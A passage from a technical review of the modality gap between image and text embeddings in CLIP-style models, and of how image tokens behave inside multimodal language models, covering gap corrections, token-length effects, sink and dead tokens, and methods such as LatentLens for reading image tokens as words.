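**Spectral embedding.** Role and colleagues build a network that links every image to every caption, weighted by their similarity, with no links between items of the same modality. They then use eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links as new coordinates, which place strongly linked items close together. The method does not use CLIP's image-to-image similarities, so two photographs are close in the new space only if they resemble the same captions. Role and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of about zero between the modalities afterwards, but the new coordinates are on a different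 scale, and tiny coordinates alone could produce that result.

**Optimal transport** shifts one cloud of points onto the other with the least total movement. Role and colleagues add a penalty when similar images move in different ways. The method matches the clouds as wholes, so an image won't necessarily move towards its own caption.

### Effects on classification and caption search

Liang and colleagues tested the shift along the gap vector by using CLIP to classify images, with a caption for each class. They tried gaps of different sizes and reported the best one for each dataset.

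| Dataset | Accuracy with original gap | Accuracy with best gap | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90.1% | 90.8% | Larger |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 66.6% | 67.4% | Smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1% | 56.5% | Smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9% | 54.0% | Larger |
| Hateful Memes | 58.0% | 58.1% | Larger |

The changes are small and go in both directions. Even these small gains overstate the method's benefit, because the original gap is one of the options, so the best result can't be worse than the original one.

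Sharma and Saxena show why shifting an image can change its predicted class. If we subtract $c\,v$ from an image embedding $x$, its score with class caption $t$ becomes

$$(x - c\,v)\cdot t = x \cdot t - c\,(v \cdot t)$$

Each class's score rises or falls by a fixed amount that depends on where its caption lies along $v$, whatever the image shows. In tests, such a shift changed 27 per cent of all predictions but lowered accuracy only from 60.7 to 58.7 per cent. It turned 7.8 per cent of the images from right to wrong and 5.8 per cent from wrong to right, and the rest of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

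They also compared four corrections on three tasks. Recall is the share of searches that find the right item near the top, and NDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 for the relevance and order of the first ten results.

| Correction | Classification accuracy | Recall, one modality of candidates | NDCG@10, mixed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each mean along the gap direction only | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
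| Delete the gap direction | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction, then rescale | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each full mean, then rescale | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Deleting a direction and then rescaling does the most harm because captions lose different amounts of length. A caption with a value of 0.3 along the deleted direction keeps 95 per cent of its length, and one with 0.5 keeps 87 per cent. Rescaling multiplies their remaining similarities by 1.05 and 1.15. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 would become 0.31 and 0.33, so the wrong caption may overtake the right one. When Sharma and Saxena adjusted the scores for this effect, they recovered 95 per cent of the lost recall.

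Deleting individual coordinates causes similar problems. Schrodi and colleagues set CLIP's coordinates to zero one after another, starting with those that differed most between the modalities, and rescaled the vectors each time. The gap gradually closed, but caption retrieval fell sharply and recovered only partly. They give the example of an image at (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption at (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption at (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). By cosine similarity, the image is closer to its own caption until the first coordinate is deleted, after which it is closer to the wrong one.

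| Coordinates kept | Cosine with own caption | Cosine with wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Last three | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| Last two | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The first coordinate dominates all three vectors, and the vector for the image's own caption is close to zero in every other coordinate. Deleting the first coordinate leaves only this tiny remainder, which then determines the caption vector's direction.

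Removing the gap can make images and texts more similar without improving accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of all phrases that contain a concept, such as "green", did the same for images, and compared the two directions. For CLIP on one dataset, shifting the text directions by the gap raised the average cosine similarity from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy at naming attributes barely changed, from 19.74 to 19.70 per cent. The shift adds the same vector to every concept's text direction, so an image's scores all change by the same amount and their order stays nearly the same.

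*UOT-Gap* (2026) compared corrections for the gap on Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs. The original CLIP embeddings ranked the right match first for 56 per cent of queries. Rotation raised this to 83 per cent, while optimal transport lowered it to 35 per cent, even though it roughly halved the transport cost between matching items, from 0.68 to 0.32. The gain from rotation needs some caution because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so it should be fitted on one set of pairs and tested on another.

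### Effects on searches that mix images and texts

Removing the gap helps most in searches across both text and images, because the gap puts every item whose modality differs from the query's at a disadvantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, demonstrated this disadvantage by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 when all documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots, but 0.02 when 99 per cent were screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked above the relevant screenshots. Giving every screenshot a similarity of zero produced nearly the same curve of NDCG@10 against the share of screenshots, which supports this explanation.

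Subtracting each modality's mean largely removed the dip. On MixBench, a collection of tests with images, texts and documents that combine both, it raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 points. It also beat a much larger embedding model by 4 points with 1/75 of the computation. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) reports that rotation also improves MixBench results for nearly all models.

Role and colleagues tested their corrections on the mixed COCO collection described earlier. The table shows how often an image's own caption appeared among the first 20 results.

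| Model | Original | PCA, 60 components | Optimal transport | Spectral, 60 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 0% | 26% | 68% |
| SigLIP | 0% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| LLM2CLIP | 8% | 0% | 46% | 85% |

PCA doesn't help because it keeps the directions with the most variance, and the gap is one of them. Transport helps in a mixed search, although it harmed the caption search on Flickr8K, because even a rough correction removes a large disadvantage. A transport fitted on one dataset doesn't always work on another. When Role and colleagues fitted it on COCO and applied it to web images with LLM2CLIP, the success rate fell from 58 to 48 per cent.

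### Robustness and medical images

A correction can leave accuracy unchanged and still make a model more reliable. Suppose that rounding or some other disturbance adds a small error $\varepsilon_j$ to the embedding of caption $j$. Its squared distance from image $x$ changes by

$$-2\,\varepsilon_j \cdot (x - y_j) + \|\varepsilon_j\|^2$$

The first term typically grows with the distance between image and caption. Closing the gap shortens that distance without changing the right caption's lead over the others, so the same error is less likely to change the answer.

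Chowers and colleagues confirmed this on several models by adding random noise to caption embeddings and by storing embeddings with fewer digits. As they closed the gap with their right-angled shift, these changes altered fewer predictions, and accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also improved accuracy when they reworded the text answers in a set of questions about images, although rewording doesn't produce the kind of noise their theory assumes. Sensitivity to wording is a practical problem, because some models lose more than 6 per cent of their accuracy when only the caption template changes. Chowers and colleagues conclude that the gap is a bug wherever robustness matters.

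Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, tested how closing the gap affects classification rather than plotting. They joined the embedding of each image, such as an X-ray, to that of its text, such as the radiologist's report, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They closed the gap in ten steps, estimating it from the training data and rescaling the vectors each time. Closing it partway improved results across four medical and four general datasets. Closing it completely sometimes lowered them slightly, mainly for medical models on two sets of retinal photographs. They recommend choosing the size of the gap for each task.

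The gap itself probably didn't cause the difference. A linear classifier can cancel any constant shift by changing its constant term, so the shift alone can't add or remove usable information. The benefit probably comes from the rescaling. Medical embeddings form very narrow cones, and for CLIP on the retinal photographs, both centroids have lengths of about 0.99. If the two cones are at right angles, a full shift shortens all vectors to about 0.7, and rescaling then enlarges the differences between patients by about 40 per cent. Larger differences are easier for a briefly trained classifier to use.

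### Clouds that overlap but disagree

Even when a correction makes the image and text embeddings overlap perfectly, images of dogs may lie among captions about lorries. Schrodi and colleagues therefore compared the order of neighbours in the two modalities. Within each modality, they averaged the embeddings of each class and listed the other classes from nearest to farthest. They then calculated the fraction of pairs whose order differed between the two lists. If the neighbours of "dog" are cat, horse, lorry among images and horse, cat, lorry among texts, one of three pairs differs, which gives 0.33. Identical lists score 0, and unrelated lists score about 0.5.

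| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Three sets of 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Except for CLIP on CIFAR-10, the orderings agree no better than chance. Contrastive training permits such disagreement because it never compares two images or two captions. For example, doubling one coordinate of every image and halving it for every caption leaves all their dot products the same but changes the distances within each modality. (Vectors of length one have less freedom than this.)

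Values so close to 0.5 are still surprising. Two lists of 99 neighbours that shared the same first five, in the same order, and were otherwise unrelated would score 0.45. The reported figures therefore suggest that even the nearest neighbours differ between the modalities, which is hard to believe of models that classify images well. An independent check would be worthwhile, especially one that also scores the nearest neighbours separately, since the order of distant classes dominates this measure.

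Other studies support the milder claim that the means are only part of the difference. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that subtracting the means aligned the centroids but did not merge the two distributions. A correction based on features their sparse autoencoders found did merge the distributions, but retrieval was worse than with simple subtraction.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, reached a similar conclusion for models that match sound with text. After subtracting the means, they looked for pairs of directions, one for audio and one for text, along which matching items vary together. The strength of this shared variation fell almost to zero within about 100 pairs, although the embeddings have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. They treated the remaining directions as private to one modality and discarded them. A system that had learned to write captions from text embeddings alone could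 then describe sounds almost as well as one trained on paired data. This suggests choosing a plot's axes by the variation the modalities share, instead of by total variance as PCA does.

### Training a model without a gap

Changing the training avoids the need to correct finished embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* introduces a loss called xNCE, which swaps some image and caption embeddings before comparing them. The standard loss compares a list of images with a list of captions. If we swap the first pair in a batch of four, the lists become

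- caption 1, image 2, image 3, image 4
- image 1, caption 2, caption 3, caption 4

Each item's correct match is still its own partner, but some wrong answers now come from the same modality. For example, caption 1 has to be closer to image 1 than to captions 2, 3 and 4. If the modalities drift apart, this becomes impossible and the loss rises. Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs makes about 2 per cent of the comparisons same-modality, and swapping half raises that to 50 per cent.

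The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several losses. The table also includes the extra loss terms of Fahim and colleagues. The last column gives the average precision, out of 100, of a linear classifier recognising objects from the image embeddings.

| Training | Centroid distance | Modality classifier | Right caption first | ImageNet accuracy | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
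| Standard loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% | 18.2 |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% | 17.9 |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% | 28.9 |
| Extra loss terms | 0.12 | 80.4% | 76.3% | 43.6% | 60.0 |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% | 70.5 |

Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs removed most of the gap with practically no effect on retrieval. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by 0.7 to 4.2 points on three smaller image collections. Raising the temperature to close the gap harmed retrieval and cut ImageNet accuracy from 51.9 to 15.5 per cent.

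The size of the gap doesn't predict performance in this table. Two models with the same centroid distance, 0.12, differ by more than ten points in ImageNet accuracy. The model with the worst retrieval has the best object recognition, so which model has better embeddings depends on the test.

The gain from xNCE may not be due to the smaller gap alone. Its temperature started at 0.02, the best of several values the researchers tried, while the standard loss started at 0.01. All the models were fine-tuned from a CLIP that already had a gap, so the results don't show what xNCE would do in training from scratch. The researchers did train from scratch on handwritten digits. In that experiment, swapping half the pairs at a temperature of 0.01 reduced the gap from 0.75 to 0.09, but a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 92.2 to 88.1 per cent.

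### Is the gap a defect?

Role and colleagues treat the gap as a defect, and the evidence from mixed searches supports this view. The original embeddings are almost useless for these searches, and subtracting two vectors fixes much of the problem. The robustness results also favour removing the gap, though the benefit is smaller and depends on how much noise the embeddings meet in practice.

The gap seems mostly harmless when the only task is ranking captions. When a correction changes accuracy, it often does so through side effects of the method, either by favouring some captions over others or by rescaling.

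The evidence that the gap is useful is weaker. Liang and colleagues doubt that having no gap is desirable, partly because of a test on about 11,000 photographs of faces, in which CLIP could choose offensive labels such as "criminal" or "gorilla". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every ethnic group, for example from 15.7 to 13.7 per cent for white faces, and hardly changed overall accuracy. But a shift raises or lowers each label's score by a fixed amount, and it may have just lowered the scores of the offensive labels. Widening the gap too far made CLIP choose animal labels more often, as one would expect if labels differ in their position along the gap direction. Adjusting the scores of the offensive labels directly would be a more precise remedy.

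Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the gap lets a model express uncertainty about individual images. This could explain why training produces a gap, but it doesn't show that a finished model needs one. The xNCE model with 1 per cent swapped did at least as well without most of the gap. Sharma and Saxena conclude that the gap is neither good nor bad in itself, which fits the evidence best as long as the task is specified.

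### What the caption of a corrected plot must say

A reader can't tell from overlapping clouds whether the model produced the overlap or the correction did. The caption should therefore state:

1. **The operation and any rescaling.** "Gap removed" could mean any of the corrections above. The caption should also say whether the correction came before or after PCA, t-SNE or UMAP.
2. **The data behind the correction.** This includes how many items the means or the rotation came from, whether they are the plotted items, and whether the method used matching pairs. For a rotation, a useful control is to shuffle the pairs and fit it again. If the clouds overlap just as well, the overlap is not evidence of correct matching.
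3. **The gap before and after.** Give the centroid distance and the accuracy of a held-out modality classifier for both versions, and show the uncorrected plot beside the corrected one if there is room.
4. **The total behind any percentages.** The variance on each PCA axis should refer explicitly to the corrected or the original embeddings.
5. **The comparisons that remain valid.** After mean subtraction without rescaling, distances within a modality are those of the original model, apart from what the projection to two dimensions distorts. Distances between images and captions are not.

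A short caption can cover most of this: "The plot shows a PCA of CLIP embeddings for 5,000 COCO images and their captions, after subtracting each modality's mean. The means were computed from the same pairs, and the embeddings were not rescaled. The centroids were 0.82 apart before subtraction. Percentages refer to the corrected embeddings. The subtraction makes the image and caption clouds overlap."

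## Where do image tokens land in a language model's input space?

Image tokens usually land well outside the region that word embeddings occupy. In four models researchers have measured, image tokens are about 6 to 66 times as long as word embeddings. In LLaVA-1.5 they also point almost at right angles to most words. A plot of image tokens and word embeddings can therefore show separate clouds even if the model understands images well. About 40 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are also nearly identical from one image to the next.

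### What the projector learns to do

In the first stage of training, the projector learns by helping the frozen language model to predict text. For an image $x$ and a caption with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, Krojer and colleagues give a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the next caption token, given the image and the tokens before it. No term in the loss compares an image token with a word embedding, so two sets of image tokens that make the caption equally likely are equally good, wherever they lie.

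Gröger and colleagues showed how loose this requirement is by building a projector without any captions. Their method, PORTAL, finds the average and the main directions of variation of the image encoder's outputs, does the same for the word embeddings, and maps the first set onto the second in order of variance. It isn't given any information about which visual feature belongs with which word. After the usual second stage of training, in which the language model also adapts, models with this projector reached 96 to 106 per cent of the scores of models with a trained one. Models with a random projector reached 82 to 100 per cent. In the two settings where PORTAL fell clearly behind, it lost most on reading text and charts, so captions probably teach the projector some fine detail.

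### How length dominates distance

*The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the lengths of visual vectors before and after the projector. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the image tokens.

| Model | Before the projector | Image tokens | Word embeddings | Image ÷ word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 ± 45.6 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 0.86 | 66 |
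| KimiVL | 137.9 | 4.8 ± 2.2 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 ± 2.0 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The standard deviation of LLaVA-1.5's token lengths is larger than their average. Lengths can't be negative, so some tokens must be far longer than 40. The other three projectors contain a normalisation layer, but their outputs still differ in length by a factor of 12 because the weights after that layer can rescale its output.

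Li and colleagues trace the length to the image encoder, whose layers keep adding to each vector without shrinking the sum. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens in nine combinations of image encoder and language model. In each combination, they found that the longest token had large values across all its coordinates, not just a few, so deleting a handful of outlying coordinates would not solve the problem.

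At these lengths, Euclidean distance is almost useless for comparing images with words. An image token of length 40 is between 38.9 and 41.1 away from every word of length 1.08, whatever they represent. Two words of that length are at most 2.2 apart. Two image tokens of length 40 are closer to each other than to the words only if their cosine similarity is above about 0.5, and at right angles they are 57 apart.

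A plot that preserves these distances shows the whole vocabulary as a small dot with image tokens scattered far around it. PCA has the same problem. With equal numbers of image tokens and words, LLaVA-1.5's words contribute about 0.03 per cent of the total squared length, so the first axes describe the image tokens, especially the longest ones.

### What cosine distance shows and hides

Dividing every vector by its length removes this effect, but images and words still differ in direction. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared the image tokens of 1,000 photographs with word embeddings in three LLaVA-type models. The average absolute cosine was between 0.06 and 0.08, or an angle of about 86 degrees. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so image tokens and words are more closely related than "nearly orthogonal" suggests. An image token could also be much closer to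 a few particular words than the average indicates.

The difference in direction persists inside the language model. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, averaged the image tokens and the text tokens of each example and compared the averages after every layer. Averages from the same modality were far more similar than averages from different modalities, so each modality occupied its own narrow cone. A t-SNE plot still showed images and texts in separate groups at layer 24.

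Cosine distance does not measure vector length, but length affects how the model works. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) multiplied all image tokens by 0.01 before they entered the language model. This leaves every cosine unchanged, so a cosine-based plot would look the same, but the model performed worse at image understanding.

### Why normalisation inside each layer does not remove the difference

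Most current language models normalise a vector only on its way into a layer's calculations. If $h$ is a token's vector and $F$ is an attention or feed-forward step, the update is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The first $h$ on the right skips this step and follows the residual path, which carries each vector from layer to layer without normalising it.

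The vectors (24, 32) and (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction but have lengths of 40 and 1. With all learned weights equal to 1, Norm turns both into (0.85, 1.13). $F$ therefore receives the same input and, other things being equal, returns the same update, say (−0.8, 0.6). Adding this update changes the long vector to (23.2, 32.6), which is almost the same direction, while the short one becomes (−0.2, 1.4), which points in a quite different direction.

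Gröger and colleagues note that, because of this normalisation, rescaling a token doesn't change its attention scores in that layer. Shukor and Cord observed that image and text vectors had similar lengths after normalisation inside a layer but still differed on the residual path. The older post-norm design normalises the sum $h + F(h)$ instead, which would largely remove the difference at the first layer.

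### How far an update turns a vector

Li and colleagues give a formula for the angle $\theta$ by which an update turns a vector:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\varphi}{\|h\| + C\cos\varphi}$$

Here $C$ is the length of the update and $\varphi$ is the angle between the update and the vector. If the update has length 1 and is at right angles to the vector, the formula reduces to $\tan\theta = 1/\|h\|$. An image token of length 40 then turns by about 1.4 degrees, and a text token of length 1.08 by about 43 degrees. With KimiVL's lengths, the image token turns by 12 degrees and the text token by 50.

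The contrast is greatest in the first layers because updates also make short vectors longer. After ten right-angled updates of length 1, the text token is 3.3 long. The next update turns it by 17 degrees, while the image token still turns by 1.4 degrees.

Li and colleagues extend the formula into a theory of how image and text vectors drift apart. It makes four assumptions:

1. Image tokens are longer than text tokens.
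2. All updates in a layer have the same length, however long the token is.
3. All updates in a layer form the same average angle with the vectors they change.
4. Each update turns its vector in a random direction.

Under these assumptions, each layer multiplies the expected cosine between an image vector and a text vector by $\cos\theta_{\text{image}}\cos\theta_{\text{text}}$. If the product of the tangents of the two angles is fixed, this factor is largest when the angles are equal. Li and colleagues conclude that unequal lengths make related images and words drift apart faster, which weakens the attention between them.

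This conclusion is doubtful. Training shapes the updates, so their directions are not random. If they were random, images and texts could only become less similar with depth. But Shukor and Cord found that the closest matches between image and caption tokens became more similar, especially in the middle layers.

The theory also assumes that the product of the two turning angles is fixed. Shortening the image tokens to the length of words raises this product, because it increases their turning angle and leaves the text's unchanged. For updates of length 1 at right angles to the tokens, the similarity is multiplied by 0.73 when the image tokens have length 40 and the text tokens 1.08, but by 0.54 when both have length 1.08. By the theory's formula, shorter image tokens would therefore make the similarity fade faster, so any benefit from shortening them needs a different explanation.

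### Do image tokens really change more slowly?

Evidence supports the simpler prediction that long vectors turn less. Li and colleagues computed the cosine between each token's vectors in consecutive layers. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, image tokens changed much less than text tokens. The difference was smaller in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, whose image tokens are shorter. Krojer and colleagues instead compared each token with its own input vector. For text, the cosine often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

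Length may not be the only cause. Krojer and colleagues suggest that image tokens need less processing because the image encoder has already combined information from the whole picture. The scaling test by Fan and colleagues is better evidence for an effect of length, because it shortened the image tokens and changed nothing else about them. The tokens then changed from layer to layer much as text tokens do.

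Ovis 2.5 is a counterexample. It builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary whose entries have an average length of 64, compared with 1.38 for its words, yet Li and colleagues found that its image and text tokens changed at almost the same rate. They suggest that using a fixed vocabulary prevents the problem. Another possibility is that the image tokens are shorter than the vocabulary entries, because each token is a weighted average of entries, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

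### Adding a normalisation layer

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy, an extra normalisation layer after the projector that initially gives image tokens the average length of a word embedding. It multiplies each normalised coordinate by a small weight, about 0.02 for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. During training, this weight also shrinks the gradients that reach the projector and the image encoder, so the researchers tested a second version that scales the gradients back up.

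They trained models with the LLaVA-1.5 design and a SigLIP image encoder. The table shows some of the scores.

| Language model and test | No added layer | Added layer | Added layer, gradients scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, image questions (MM-Star) | 37.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reading text in images (OCRBench) | 40.7 | 45.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, text-only knowledge (MMLU) | 45.2 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
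| Llama-3.2-3B, average of nine tests | 59.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, image questions (MM-Star) | 50.3 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading text in images (OCRBench) | 47.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

The layer clearly helped the Llama model. For Qwen, the simple version had mixed results, and the second version raised scores on five image tests by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

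The largest gain, 8 points on MMLU, is surprising because that test contains no images. The length of image tokens can't affect the model's answers on MMLU, so the added layer must have changed what the language model learned in training. It may have protected existing language skills that long image tokens would otherwise have disrupted. The layer also gives all image tokens similar lengths, which could help whether or not those lengths match the lengths of word tokens.

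An exact match may not be ideal. After the first stage of training, the layer's average weight had grown from about 0.02 to 0.04, which makes the image tokens roughly twice as long as word tokens. Li and colleagues say that some difference in the rate of change may be appropriate.

Fan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their scaling test, arguing that the projector makes image tokens long so that the tokens pass through the early layers almost unchanged. But they shortened the tokens of a finished model, whose weights had adapted to long ones. A factor of 0.01 also reduces a typical length of 40 to 0.4, less than half the length of a word token. Li and colleagues trained their models with short tokens from the start. The results are compatible if a finished model depends on the token lengths it was trained with, but a new model can learn to use shorter tokens.

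### Sink, dead and alive tokens

The discussion so far has treated all image tokens as one group. Fan and colleagues sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens by direction, using 10,000 COCO photographs. They put tokens in the same cluster if their cosine similarity with a chosen token was at least 0.9, which means they pointed within 26 degrees of it. They then compared the cluster centroids across images and distinguished three kinds of token.

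| Kind | Approximate share | Variation between images | Attention from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 10% | Almost none | High for those that act as sinks in the language model |
| Dead | 30% | Almost none | Low |
| Alive | 60% | Considerable | Higher than for dead tokens |

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of the input. Some of the sinks here come from the image encoder, and others become sinks only inside the language model.

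In each image, the dead tokens form a cluster with more tokens than all other clusters combined. The average cosine similarity between their centroids in different images was above 0.98, and thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 gave similar clusters. The dead tokens become a distinct group around layer 21 of the image encoder's 24 layers and barely change in the language model. They make up nearly a third of the image tokens but receive less than 8 per cent of the attention from text to the image.

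Fan and colleagues also drew a t-SNE plot of image tokens and word embeddings. The alive tokens lie around the centre of the words, and the dead tokens form separate islands. The islands are good evidence that many dead tokens are nearly identical, because t-SNE draws nearly identical vectors as a tight group. The cosines in the full space show that the dead tokens point away from the words. The distance between the islands and the words in the plot is only weak evidence of this, and it could also reflect vector length if the plot used Euclidean distances.

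The 60 per cent of tokens counted as alive are those left after removing the other two kinds, so they may not all contain useful information.

### What happens when tokens are removed

Fan and colleagues tested whether the model needs each kind of token by deleting that kind at the language model's input. The average covers 12 benchmarks, and the last column covers three in which the model must find a described object in a photograph.

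| Tokens removed | Average score | Finding objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Removing the dead tokens raised the average score by one point, almost entirely because the model got better at finding objects. Removing the same number of alive tokens lowered every group of scores, so the distinction is useful.

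But the alive tokens are also highly redundant. Removing about half of them, as in the last row, lowers the average by only 2.6 points. A token can therefore contain information about the image and still be dispensable, because other tokens contain the same information.

Padding may explain part of the dead cluster. It fills a quarter of the patches for a typical COCO photograph of 640 × 480 pixels. These padding patches would look the same in every image and contain no information about the scene. Marking the dead tokens on the photographs would show how many lie in the padding.

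The three kinds do not appear in every multimodal model. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses the same image encoder, has nearly the same clusters, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL have no such repetitive clusters. Fan and colleagues attribute their absence to richer image encoders. Differences in padding could also contribute, since Qwen2.5-VL roughly preserves an image's proportions instead of padding it to a square. Applying the 60 per cent figure to newer models would require repeating the analysis.

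### Do long encoder vectors describe the whole image?

The sinks that come from the image encoder are its abnormally long patch vectors, and researchers disagree about what these contain. The usual view, based on Darcet and colleagues' classifier tests on DINOv2, is that they store information about the whole image.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found that in other plain vision transformers, too, long vectors were better than ordinary ones for classifying images. In PVT-b2, a hierarchical model that merges patches in stages, the long vectors were instead worse for classification but predicted their positions perfectly.

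Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, extended the case to LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted encoder vectors longer than 100 as sinks, which gave three to five per image, and reported three main results:

- **Attention.** Each sink received 1.13 per cent of the attention from the generated answer, compared with 0.15 per cent for an ordinary image token.
- **Words.** They passed image tokens through the language model with attention to the image tokens blocked, so these could not exchange information, and recorded the words it predicted. For 300 images of cats and 300 of people, the sinks produced words for the main subject far more often than the other tokens did.
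- **Tasks.** With the sinks as the only image tokens, the model did well on questions about simple images. On questions about details in complex images, it did better without the sinks.

The result on simple images needs a comparison with a model that receives no image tokens, since a model may be able to answer some of these questions from the text alone. The word predictions are stronger evidence, because images of cats and people could not lead to different words if the sinks contained nothing specific to the image.

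Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the same model. They averaged each image's long encoder vectors, using a length cutoff of 75, and compared the averages across 1,000 images. Every pair of averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Deleting these tokens left the benchmark average almost unchanged, at 52.8. Fan and colleagues also found that the language model gave these tokens little attention, which contradicts the attention figures of Luo and colleagues. The different cutoffs may select somewhat different tokens, but it is unclear whether this explains the contradiction.

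*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* also counts against the usual view, though less directly. It found that in DINOv2, features from long patch vectors grouped images by structure and texture, while features from registers grouped them by meaning. Removing the register features disrupted the model's representations more than removing the patch features did.

The high cosines and the deletion test do not rule out that the long vectors carry information about the image. Suppose each vector is the sum of a component of length 100 that is the same in every image and a component of length 10 that depends on the image. If all these components are at right angles to one another, two such vectors have a cosine of 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. The image-dependent component is still about a third as long as an average output of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, and a classifier can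 learn to ignore the constant component.

The deletion test shows that the model doesn't need these tokens, but not what they contain. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, adding registers to the class token did not improve classification, which suggests that a model can store whole-image information in several places. The evidence is therefore compatible with long vectors that combine a large constant component with a rough description of the image, most of which is duplicated elsewhere.

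In plots, this constant component also pulls the long vectors from all images into one tight cluster, which makes them all look the same. Subtracting the average long vector before plotting would be a fairer test of whether they differ. If the vectors from images of cats and people then form separate groups, they contain information about the image.

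## Can image tokens be read as words?

Image tokens can often be read as words. When Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with the vectors of words in sentences, an automated judge rated about two thirds of the tokens as readable on average. The figures were much lower when the same tokens were compared with isolated words from the vocabulary. A readable label is good evidence that a token contains information related to the word, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information in its answer.

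### Three labels for one patch

Suppose an image token $h$ comes from a patch that shows a clock on a church tower. Three common methods label the token by scoring a list of candidates and keeping the best few, often five.

**Nearest-word lookup** compares the token with the language model's input vocabulary. (Papers call it EmbeddingLens or EmbedLens.) If $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, the score is

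$$s_w = \cos(h, e_w)$$

**The logit lens** uses the output vocabulary matrix, which the model normally applies after its last layer to choose the next word. This matrix has one vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary entry, and the score is

$$s_w = u_w \cdot \text{Norm}(h)$$

where Norm is the model's final normalisation. Researchers first used this method on text. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA's image tokens and found that they become easier to read in later layers.

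**LatentLens**, which Krojer and colleagues introduced in 2026, compares the token with words in context. It runs a large set of captions through the language model and stores the words' vectors at several layers. If $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $t$ in caption $j$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$s_{j,t,\ell} = \cos\bigl(h,\; r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

The label is the matching word together with its caption. Language models process text from left to right, so the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also contains information from the words before it.

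Suppose all vectors have two coordinates and the token for the clock patch is (3, 4). The candidates below are invented to show how the scores work.

| Method | Candidate | Candidate's vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-word lookup | "clock" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Nearest-word lookup | "bread" | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Logit lens | "clock" | (1, 0) | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | "wise" | (0.5, 1) | 1.56 |
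| LatentLens | "clocks" in the tower caption, layer 1 | (3, 1) | 0.82 |
| LatentLens | "clocks" in the tower caption, layer 8 | (2, 3) | 0.998 |

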